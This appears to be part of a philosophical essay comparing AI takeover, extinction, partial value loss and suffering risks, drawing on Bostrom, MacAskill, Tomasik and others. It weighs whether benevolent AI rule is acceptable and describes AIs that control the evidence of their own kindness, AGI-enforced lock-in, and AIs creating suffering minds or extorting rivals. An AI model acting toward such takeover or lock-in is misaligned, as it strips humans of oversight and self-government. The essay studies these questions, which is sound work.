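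That answers the charge of speciesism but not the question of how much humanity's survival is worth. In Barnett's example, the delay costs roughly eight billion people the cure and lowers the risk by one percentage point. For this to be a good exchange, the survival of humanity would have to be worth as much as

8 billion ÷ 0.01 = 800 billion

such losses, which is several times the number of people who have ever lived. Someone can love humanity a great deal and still find that excessive.

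### Comfortable people under AI rule

In the future where AIs rule and humans live comfortably on Earth, the AIs could also be kind, want people to thrive, and be better at helping them do so than any human government has been.

Bostrom's calculation gives very little reason to object to a takeover that people survive. He suggests that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", since it might well not kill everyone. If half of all people survived a takeover, roughly Greenblatt's guess, and lived another 1,400 years, the average person could expect 700 more years even if a takeover were certain. This depends on the AIs sharing their medicine. If the survivors got only the 40 years they would have had anyway, the average would be 20, and building the AI would halve remaining life expectancy.

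This sum leaves out loss of control, which could be included as a lower quality of life. A person who cared only about quality-adjusted years would refuse 700 years in place of 40 only if a year under AI rule was worth less than 40 ÷ 700, or about 6%, of a year today. Hardly anyone would rate a healthy, comfortable life that low because of who makes the laws. So anyone who thinks AI rule is a grave wrong probably objects to something other than how good each year would be.

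People ruled by kind AIs might have no protection if the AIs changed or were mistaken about what humans need, because humans would have no way to remove them. Self-government is partly insurance, and people would need it less if they knew that the AIs' kindness would last. But this would be very hard to know, since the AIs could control most of the evidence.

Other complaints would remain even if the AIs' kindness were guaranteed. The political philosopher Philip Pettit discusses slaves whose kindly master never interferes with them. They may live well, but only because the master allows it. Bales calls this domination. These AIs are much less frightening than a master because they can't have a change of heart, but that doesn't give people any say in how they are ruled.

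AI rule could also be an insult. Parents overrule a five-year-old for the child's own good, but the same treatment insults an adult, even when the parents are right. AI rule could be insulting in this way even if AIs knew so much more than people that the comparison with small children was fair, because adults don't claim the right to run their own lives on the grounds that nobody else knows better. A surgeon, for example, has to ask before operating, despite knowing far more about the heart than the patient does.

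### Does it matter if nobody asked them?

The patient in Bostrom's analogy can choose whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked most of the eight billion people whose lives would be at stake if a superintelligence were launched. Those who decide may be unusually fond of risk or expect to profit from the launch. Even if the launch were in everyone's interest, going ahead without asking people would be like operating on a sleeping stranger whom the surgeon could easily have woken.

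Consent would also make a difference to AI rule, though its terms would matter. If people voted to let AIs make certain decisions and could take the power back, they would still be governing themselves, much as a country does when it lets its central bank set interest rates. If the vote were irrevocable, AI rule would have the consent of the people who voted for it, but not of those who voted against it or of later generations.

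One might object that people already have little say in how they are governed. They live under constitutions they never agreed to, and a single vote almost never decides an election. If that isn't a terrible wrong, it is hard to see why rule by kinder and more competent AIs would be one.

This is a good objection to the idea that legitimate government requires everyone's consent. But citizens of a democracy share power with others who have no greater right to it, and together they can change the rules they inherited. Under permanent AI rule, humans couldn't change the rules even if they all agreed. Most people would be just as powerless under a permanent human dictatorship, so someone who cares about self-government has little reason to prefer a human dictator to equally kind AIs. A fair vote beforehand would remove part of the wrong, but the power to reverse the decision would remove much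 more, because without it even a unanimous vote would bind people who had no part in it.

Extinction would still be worse than AI rule. Most people would presumably rather live comfortably under AIs than die, and many would give up their parliament to save a child with cancer. They could be right to accept the bargain and still resent an AI that imposed it on them.

The claim to self-government also covers much less than the cosmic endowment. People have a strong claim to decide how their own societies work, but that claim is hard to extend to billions of galaxies where nobody lives. Humans who kept secure control of only the Solar System could complain that the division was unfair, or mourn what they might have built elsewhere, but they would still decide how they themselves lived.

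## Futures that keep only part of their possible value

People could avoid every AI disaster, keep control of all the galaxies within reach, and still get very little of the value those galaxies could hold. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought argue in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025) that this is what to expect unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to do better. They think only a narrow range of the likely futures achieves most of the possible value.

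A future that keeps only part of its possible value could still be pleasant to live in. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), which launched the essay series, describes Cockaigne, a land in medieval myth where everyone stays young and has as much food and sex as they like. A medieval peasant might think that people in rich countries live there now, yet those countries are far from perfect. Our own idea of utopia could fall just as far short of what is possible.

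MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026) to the series assigns a value of 0 to the total extinction of life from Earth and 1 to a best feasible future. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well someone thinks things could go, so that person expects only one future in 10,000 to be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it achieves at least 90% of that value, and mostly great if it achieves at least 50%. Values between 0 and 1 are defined by gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. Going from 50% to 60% is therefore worth as much as going from 0% to 10%.

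Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a "common-sense utopia" to test intuitions about this scale. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, science still advances, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Depending on the theory of value, this future might be worth nearly 1 or almost exactly 0.

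### When one flaw spoils the rest

Past societies could do well by their own standards while doing something terribly wrong, such as keeping slaves. Today people slaughter over 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year, and most people hardly think about it. A future civilisation would have more chances to go wrong. It might mistreat digital minds, create far too few people or far too many, leave most of space unused, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. People who have all the human values could make any of these mistakes, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about the fragility of value concerned minds that lack some human value.

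Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several such factors. Suppose there are six, and civilisation achieves 70% of what is possible on each. The future is then worth

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12,

or about 12% of the best feasible future. To be mostly great, it would need about 89% on every factor, and to be near-best, about 98%.

Multiplying is correct when each factor scales everything else, as the width of a field scales its area. A totalist can calculate total well-being as the number of galaxies in use, times the people per galaxy, times the well-being per person. If each of these is at 70% of its maximum, the total is about 34% of its maximum. But if knowledge, art and friendship are separate goods whose values add together, then 70% of each gives 70% overall.

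Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, gives chronic pain as a reason to multiply the factors of value, since it can greatly reduce well-being in an otherwise good life. This argument works better for a person than for a civilisation. Pain spoils the other good things in a life because the same person experiences them all, but in a civilisation the people who suffer may not be the people who flourish.

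The factors also have to be independent if the numbers are chances of success. If civilisation has a 70% chance of getting each of six things right, and getting one right doesn't make the others more likely, it has a 12% chance of getting them all right. If the same habit of careful thought decides all six, the chance could be as high as 70%.

A forum critique, *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, objects that with hundreds of factors the expected value could be as low as 10^−20 of that of a near-best future. Multiplying 437 factors of 90% each gives that figure. But the number of factors depends on how finely they are divided, since one factor at 90% is equivalent to two at about 95%. The critique's more serious objection is that factors between 0 and 1 can never multiply to a negative number, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

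### Which moral views make the target narrow

On some views, value is unbounded and linear in resources, which means that using twice as much matter and energy equally well always creates twice the value. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, MacAskill applied such a view to a common-sense utopia that never leaves the solar system. About 10^22 stars are within reach, so this utopia would have less than one part in 10^22 of the possible value. On this view, a gamble with a one in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around every star, and extinction soon otherwise, would be better than the utopia.

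MacAskill said that this "seems wild", and that no other problem for classical utilitarianism troubles him more. He is uneasy even at far better odds, such as a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear view, that gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 = 2 utopias, so people should give up a guaranteed utopia to take it.

On a linear view, settling every star would not be enough if people used the stars badly. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether the best uses of resources are over a thousand times better than almost all the other likely ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years. On the other hand, many sensations grow only with the logarithm of whatever causes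 them. MacAskill and Assadi also compare ten years as good as the best moments of your life with three days of the best possible experience followed by ten years that are neutral overall. Anyone who prefers the ten good years must think that the best possible experience is at most about 1,200 times better than their own best moments. But people did not evolve for joy, so their preferences may be a poor guide to how good an experience can be. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right.

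The target is much wider if value has a ceiling. One such view adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a function that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent:

V = tanh(total well-being).

Suppose, for illustration, that one common-sense utopia counts as 1 unit of well-being. One utopia is then worth 76% of the maximum possible value, two are worth 96%, and three are worth over 99%. Under this assumption, people who settled only the solar system would have a mostly great future.

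The ceiling on value has to be low enough that ordinary utopias come close to it, but high enough that the present world does not. A ceiling also has the strange consequence that how much good people can do now depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because past well-being counts toward the total. If the universe contains a great many aliens, humanity can change that total only slightly, and value is almost linear over such a small change. Someone with a bounded view should then act much as if value were linear.

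Views with ceilings differ in how they count bad things. Suppose a civilisation produces 20 units of good and 5 of bad. If the bad is subtracted first, the result is tanh(15), which is almost exactly 1. If goods and bads each have their own limit, the result is

tanh(20) − tanh(5) ≈ 0,

because both have practically reached it. With separate limits, a civilisation can therefore produce four times as much good as bad and still be worth nothing.

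### Will people converge on the right values?

People are more likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether people will aim at the best futures. For that to happen on a large scale, most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

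They would need to want to do whatever is best. Someone with this motive might help the poor because she believes that is best, and she would change course if she heard a better argument for something else. A person who helps the poor because she cares about them might carry on even if she learned that something else did more good.

People now agree on the value of things like health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose, but that agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support a hospital today. With advanced technology, the first might choose a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider almost worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking in different directions from the same spot. After ten metres people are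 still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

The record of moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. Modern people naturally approve of the process that led to their own values. Much of the progress also came from oppressed groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and digital minds might not if their makers designed them never to complain.

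Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and show them arguments they would never have thought of, but people may not want that kind of advice. If you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you would conclude the money should go to strangers, you would probably still buy the present. Politicians likewise tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice.

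A more promising argument is that wealth will make people altruistic. Most people want only so much for themselves, so someone who owns a galaxy and has even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all of it on doing good. Greenblatt's case for human control also relied on altruists getting most of the computing power because others want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that selfish wants can be endless too. People might collect galaxies as a hobby, or want more shrines to themselves than a rival has. They also estimate that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Billionaires are an imperfect guide to how people with galaxies would behave, but their giving offers little support for the idea that generosity grows with wealth.

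Their main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the correct view is probably strange enough that many people would not want to follow it, or would avoid learning about it in case it changed their minds. If there aren't, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical systems produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best.

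This argument is persuasive if the best future has to be exactly right, as it does on many linear views. On a view where value has a low upper limit, rough agreement about happiness and freedom might be enough.

In an earlier book, MacAskill had put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him closer to 10%, and he has since settled on 5–10%. Bentham's Bulldog, who now works for Forethought, puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten in *The case for trying to make good futures better*. If all other futures with survivors are 1% as good, as he supposes in a simple model, the expected value is

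0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11,

or 11%. On that model the average hides a sharp split, since nine futures in ten are worth only 1%.

### Trade between value systems

Much of MacAskill's remaining optimism comes from trade. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them while owning very little of the world's wealth, because other collectors would rather have the money. Groups with different moral views could trade in the same way. Suppose totalists are 1% of the population and start with 1% of the galaxies, while everyone else mainly wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way. The majority could keep the Milky Way and trade their other galaxies to the totalists for something they want more, giving each group a future close to the best it could imagine.

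Groups with different values can also share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others only wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Each side would then get more of what it values than if they had split the galaxies in half. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals and make them binding.

Trade helps much less when several groups each want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both think worship matters most but believe in different gods. Each could make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other believer, because no act of worship satisfies both. If two such groups have equal shares of the galaxies, each gets about half of what it wants, and no trade between them improves on that.

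The share that a good view starts with then matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences, who would want ever more galaxies, as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists make up about 1% of the people with linear preferences. If that group divides the galaxies equally and its other members put their 99% to worthless uses, the future has 1% of its possible value. Even this figure assumes that the altruists agree on what is valuable and are right.

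Trade also requires that some of the people with power have the right values, and if a handful of people hold all the power, perhaps none of them does. A majority could also ban what a minority most wants to do, as the charter that leaves galaxies idle would. The timing of a deal matters too, because people of ordinary wealth might settle for a secure and comfortable life and let others have the distant galaxies, but once they are extremely rich they may want the galaxies as well.

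### How threats spoil the trade

Bargaining also allows extortion. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably think the world would be better without Alice. People with the correct moral view may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat.

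The damage depends on how heavily bad things weigh against good ones. Suppose that groups devote 1% of all resources to carrying out threats and the other 99% to the best possible uses. If suffering weighs ten times as much as happiness from the same resources, the future is worth

0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89,

which is just below near-best. If it weighs a hundred times as much, the result is −0.01, and the threats have cancelled everything else. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill's own estimate of the extra weight is around four to ten times.

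The table shows whether Forethought thinks trade would lead to a mostly great future if a small minority has the correct view and wants to act on it.

| Correct moral view | Some groups carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, bads subtracted from goods first, bads not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling on value, bads subtracted first, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
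| Ceiling on value, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely if other groups want incompatible things | Still doubtful |
| No ceiling, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Still doubtful |

Preventing threats helps most on views that put an upper limit on value, because a small share of the galaxies is then enough to achieve nearly all possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

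### How a shortfall becomes permanent

A civilisation that achieves 10% of its potential might still improve later. In the past, bad rulers died, their children disagreed with them, and rivals or new inventions overturned what they had built. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how each of these sources of change could end.

One way is through institutions run by AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. MacAskill takes this idea from an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A government that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent in four steps:

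1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give it control of the police and armed forces, or make all military and police robots obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted away from its goals.

The last step has no equivalent in human government. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent.

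Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who did die could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to love the regime. Well-meaning people could do similar damage by giving every new mind the moral opinions of their own day. People might also alter themselves so that no evidence could weaken their religious faith or their loyalty to a party.

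Concentrated power removes outside pressure as well. A world government has no foreign rivals, and a dictator never has to defend a moral view against someone who disagrees. If power is spread across space instead, the first division of the stars might last forever, because distance could make a star system so hard to conquer that even a weak owner could hold it. MacAskill thinks launching small probes to every star in the Milky Way, and to the other galaxies within reach, might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so people might have to decide how to divide them quite soon after AGI arrives.

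A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 to make itself secure for the next 40, so it would not need a perfect plan at the start.

In all these cases, AIs can do exactly what people tell them, and a flawed constitution becomes harder to correct the more faithfully AIs enforce it. Preventing an AI takeover therefore keeps humans in charge but does not guarantee that they will use the galaxies well.

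MacAskill considers lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. In the discussion that Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* accepts that some changes could last but questions whether anyone can predict if they will be good or bad. Immortal rulers, for example, might learn from their mistakes and grow wiser than mortal ones. This difficulty of prediction is a good reason to doubt that people today know which changes to promote, but a shortfall in value could be permanent even if nobody predicted it.

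### Is it right to call this a loss?

People in a common-sense utopia have health, friends, freedom and a beautiful planet. The claim that their civilisation has lost nearly all its value sounds absurd, and on a person-affecting view it is wrong, because everyone who exists is doing very well.

Moorhouse himself acknowledges a potential "missing mood" in measuring futures as fractions of the best one. He points out that all the joy, freedom and discovery in a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one "would be entirely real" and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved so far, though such a future may sound barren. The present world, even without its suffering, might also be worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible future.

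A low score doesn't mean that life would be bad, which answers the complaint about tone. Someone who inherits a million pounds is rich even if a lawyer's mistake cost them a billion. But people still dispute whether the missing value is real, because unlike the billion pounds, which the heir could have spent, it depends on a theory that many reject.

The utopia that stays in the solar system is worth less than 10^−22 on the linear view and 76% on the illustrative view with a ceiling, even though the people and their lives are the same in both cases. MacAskill finds serious problems with both kinds of view and has no alternative he is happy with. Someone who thinks each view is equally likely to be right might average the scores and get 38%, but that assumes the best feasible future is equally valuable on both. If stubbing a toe is instead equally bad on both, far more is at stake on the linear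 view, which can then dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi list several ways to make such comparisons and report no consensus on which is right, or even on whether the comparisons are meaningful.

People who don't believe in objective moral facts can still use the scale by asking what they would value after ideal reflection. The same future might then be near-best for one person and nearly worthless for another, and neither would be wrong.

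The top of the scale also depends on who is using it, because a best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of a particular person's expectations. Suppose an optimist thinks people might fill a billion galaxies with happy lives, and a pessimist thinks they could realistically fill ten million at most. If both think value increases in proportion to the number of galaxies filled, a civilisation that fills five million scores 0.5% for the optimist and 50% for the pessimist, who would call it mostly great.

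## Futures worse than extinction

A future that contains more bad than good doesn't clearly fit under extinction, AI takeover or partial value loss. On Forethought's scale, where empty extinction is 0, such a future scores below 0. Partial value loss excludes it by definition, and it need not involve an AI takeover, because humans could also cause it.

For a totalist, an AI takeover is worse than an asteroid that kills everyone only if the AIs' universe is worth less than 0. Suppose the human future would have been worth 0.5 and the AIs' universe is worth −0.2. The loss is then 0.5 from the asteroid and 0.7 from the takeover.

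### Suffering risks

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one that could bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The paper starts from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. In one study of severely ill hospital patients, most rated being unable to get out of bed, or needing a feeding tube to live, as worse than dying. The same could be true of civilisations. Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks included a "hellish" severity beyond "terminal", but he gave no concrete examples.

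Sotala and Gloor describe three outcomes of increasing scope:

- Astronomical suffering: at some time, part of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- Net suffering: at some time, mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones.
- Pan-generational net suffering: miserable lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

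A future can contain astronomical suffering and still be good overall. If 10^20 people are alive and one in a million is in agony, that is 10^14 people, hundreds of times as many as have ever lived. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might still call this civilisation mostly great. Classical utilitarians could even accept a period of net suffering if it led to more happiness later, but not pan-generational net suffering. These definitions are based on the number of lives and leave out intensity, but a future could also be bad overall because a minority suffers far more intensely than the majority enjoys itself.

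The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) says that, for people who prioritise preventing suffering, neither human extinction nor the loss of an intergalactic civilisation is the main reason for concern about AI.

### How powerful AIs could cause suffering

An AI that settled space would need a great many workers, either robots or programs. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do that. If so, an AI might build workers that feel pain because they would be the most efficient. Such minds, known as suffering subroutines, might feel little pleasure to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor discuss a psychological theory on which fear and disgust trigger specific useful responses, while joy leads to play, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers and supplied everything they needed might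 therefore give them the capacity for fear without the capacity for joy.

The number of minds that could suffer depends partly on whether AIs are conscious and partly on the work they do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) thinks that robots that avoid danger much as animals do could plausibly feel something like fear or stress. Even with physical pain switched off, a robot might be distressed at failing its task. But he points out that a finished paperclip factory could run on simple, inflexible machinery with only a few intelligent supervisors.

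An AI could bring about a future worse than extinction without being cruel, if it were indifferent to suffering and had a use for minds that suffer. It might simulate human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them through experiments to learn about psychology, and delete them afterwards. It could rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate where aliens are likely to be, which would repeat all the suffering of wild animals. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

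An AI that obeys people could do the same things if its makers told it to care only about humans, or only about minds sufficiently like human ones. Alignment would then have succeeded in the ordinary sense, without a takeover. An AI with classical utilitarian goals would prefer workers that don't suffer, but it might use workers that do if designing the other kind took longer and it was in a great hurry to settle the galaxies.

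Conflict between powerful AIs could also lead to a future worse than extinction, because one AI could make minds suffer to extort a rival that cares about them. This is a problem for an otherwise attractive safety measure, which is to give an AI a simple backup goal in case its main goal turns out to be faulty. Sotala and Gloor warn that if the backup goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligences would have a reason to create suffering to coerce that AI.

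Some of the worst outcomes could come from AIs whose goals are almost right. Tomasik imagines an AI that is supposed to create vast numbers of happy simulated people but skimps on detail to save computing power, so that the people go mad. A paperclip maximiser would be very unlikely to make this mistake, because it isn't trying to create people. If humans still controlled the AI, they would probably notice and fix the problem. Tomasik therefore thinks the danger may be greatest when alignment research is good enough to get an AI's goals close to human values but not good enough to keep people in control. A single reversed sign might also make an AI with a full description of human values maximise the opposite. Yudkowsky has suggested never giving an AI such a description, so that no small error could make it pursue outcomes worse than death.

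### Would human control mean less suffering?

Tomasik scored how much suffering a typical uncontrolled AI might cause compared with one inspired by human values. He used arbitrary units and said the numbers were made up.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake, such as violent games with conscious characters | – | −100 |
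| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10 | – |
| Unknown physics that allows a bigger or longer-lasting universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Humans have more empathy than a typical AI would, so they might experiment less cruelly. But they are also more interested in creating minds like their own, and some enjoy hurting others. By Tomasik's scores, the human-inspired AI causes about 9% more suffering, but the difference means very little. If the simulations that people value scored −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired AI would cause slightly less suffering. Tomasik says that the analysis has "huge error bars" and that something he left out might matter more than everything on the list.

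He has also given a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would cause less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI, according to Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause*. That leans the opposite way from his scores, but both are close to even. Vinding adds that people have debated the question at some length without reaching a consensus.

### Is human survival good in expectation?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) make the best-known case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They compare the preferences of whoever shapes the future with those people today would have after ideal reflection. Future agents might want the same things, the exact opposite, or something unrelated. The exact opposite is very unlikely, since there are so many other things to want. Far more people also wish others well than are sadistic or vengeful.

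Indifferent agents could still do great harm as a side effect, as factory farming does. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but expect deliberate effort to matter more. With the same resources, someone who designs minds to be as happy as possible should create far more happiness than the suffering a robot builder causes by accident. If many more people want to create blissful minds than tormented ones, the total value could be positive even if most of those with power don't care either way. This assumes that intense happiness is about as easy to create as intense suffering, and counts for about as much.

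Their other method, extrapolating from the present, gives no clear answer. If they weight each animal's welfare by its neuron count, a future in which today's civilisation spreads through space has positive value. If they use the square root of the neuron count, which makes small animals count for relatively more, the suffering of wildlife makes the value negative. Overall, they think that human settlement of space has positive expected value on a majority of views on which welfare matters, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative expected value only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bad things.

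Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on s-risks, replied that such views deserve more weight. He argued, among other things, that good futures may need many things to go right at once, whereas pain is bad on its own. A world of mindless pleasure might be only slightly good, but a world of pure pain would be terrible. If so, a future well short of the best will contain little of what makes life valuable and may still contain a lot of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument that great futures are a narrow target makes this worry more serious.

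DiGiovanni also doubts that people will get round to helping wild animals, and thinks they might spread wildlife instead. A one in a million chance of creating wildlife, real or simulated, on the scale of a million Earths would add, in expectation, as much wildlife as the Earth has now. That would be enough to cancel the benefit of removing all wild-animal suffering here.

Someone who expects human settlement of space to be bad might still want humanity to survive, because whoever settled the galaxies instead could be worse. DiGiovanni turns this into a condition. Let p be the probability that others settle space if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse their settlement would be than ours. Human survival is then the lesser evil only if

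p × x > 1.

If an asteroid kills everyone and p is 25%, the aliens or new species on Earth that replace humans must be more than four times as bad as humans. They might have to be worse still, because they would start much later and reach fewer galaxies.

After an AI takeover, p is close to 1, so x only has to be slightly above 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement guided by human values would be better on nearly all moral views, so even someone very pessimistic about humanity should probably see preventing extinction by misaligned AI as good. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that unaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Tomasik's totals give an x of 210 ÷ 228, or about 0.92. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are therefore too confident about takeover for anyone who cares only about suffering. Their case is much stronger for people who also value happiness,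 since humans are more likely than indifferent AIs to create it on purpose.

They are also more sceptical than many optimists about leaving the decision to later generations. If people were wise enough to see that settling space would be a mistake, they would probably have settled it fairly well anyway, and cruel or indifferent rulers wouldn't stop. In a model where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of stopping later was worth only 0.07.

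### How much should suffering count?

MacAskill tentatively weights suffering four to ten times as heavily as happiness, to allow for uncertainty between moral views. To see how this affects the ranking, suppose that a human-controlled future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. An AI-controlled future contains a quarter as much happiness, or 25 units, in line with Christiano's and Greenblatt's guesses about value, and 4.6 units of suffering, which matches the ratio of Tomasik's totals. The value of each future is its happiness minus its suffering times the weight, and empty extinction is worth 0.

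| Weight on suffering | Human control | AI takeover | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 20.4 | Human control, takeover, empty extinction |
| 4 | 80 | 6.6 | Human control, takeover, empty extinction |
| 10 | 50 | −21 | Human control, empty extinction, takeover |
| 30 | −50 | −113 | Empty extinction, human control, takeover |
| Only suffering counts | −5 | −4.6 | Empty extinction, takeover, human control |

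Human control is the best outcome throughout MacAskill's range. But takeover becomes worse than empty extinction at a weight of about 5.4, so people at opposite ends of the range would disagree about which of the two is worse. This result depends heavily on the invented amounts. With a fifth as much suffering, takeover would stay better than empty extinction up to a weight of about 27. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, which is partly why he still tends to favour work on improving good futures.

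But his own pessimism about flourishing leaves less room for error. If a surviving civilisation produces only 5% of the happiness in a best feasible future, and suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, then suffering equal to just 0.5% of the best future's happiness cancels all the happiness that civilisation produces. A future with partial value loss could then easily be worse than nothing.

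In the last row of the table, no amount of happiness makes up for suffering. DiGiovanni defends a less extreme view, on which happiness can be good but can't outweigh sufficiently intense suffering. He objects that totalism implies something horrible, that a world of people in torment, plus enough others whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a world where everyone is blissfully happy. Multiplying suffering by ten doesn't avoid this, because ten times as many barely happy people would still outweigh it. But his view also has an implication that is very hard to accept, that an empty universe is better than a paradise of trillions in which one person is tortured.

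Risk aversion can have a similar effect without any special weight on suffering. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that people should choose by rules that give extra weight to the worst cases, and finds that these rules sometimes favour hastening extinction.

DiGiovanni opposes actively trying to increase the risk of extinction, especially by violence. Such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray people with other values. They could also cause a catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone, and the survivors might settle space with crueller values than people have now.

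## Comparing the outcomes in one calculation

Weighing the chance of a catastrophe against the quality of the futures that avoid one requires putting both on the same scale. In the supplement to the Better Futures essays, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell do this with two numbers, S for surviving and F for flourishing. S is the chance that nothing happens this century to make the future nearly worthless. F is the expected value of the future if no such event happens. The overall expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

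### Deriving the formula

As before, value means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, on a scale where empty extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

1. Set aside everything before 2100. Longtermists hold that the most important thing about the biggest decisions is how they affect the far future, so for them the later part dominates.
2. Split the later part by whether life from Earth survives this century. Expected value is the chance of survival times the value if it survives, plus the chance of extinction times the value if it doesn't. Extinction is worth 0, so the second part drops out.
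3. Split the survivors into those who last for something like a billion years and those who die out much sooner. If nearly all value lies far ahead, an early end adds almost nothing.
4. Assume that nobody today can change the chance of surviving those later centuries. That chance then multiplies the value of every option equally, so it can't affect which option is best, and MacAskill and Trammell divide it out.
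5. Widen "not surviving" to include any event that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of 0.

The last step is needed because hardly any AI takeover would have a value of exactly 0. Without it, most work on AI risk would count as improving the futures of survivors. MacAskill and Trammell also assume that F is positive, since otherwise lowering S would be better than raising it.

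They suggest 80% for S and 10% for F, which makes the future worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The table shows what different improvements would add.

| Change | S | F | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | – |
| Remove all risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
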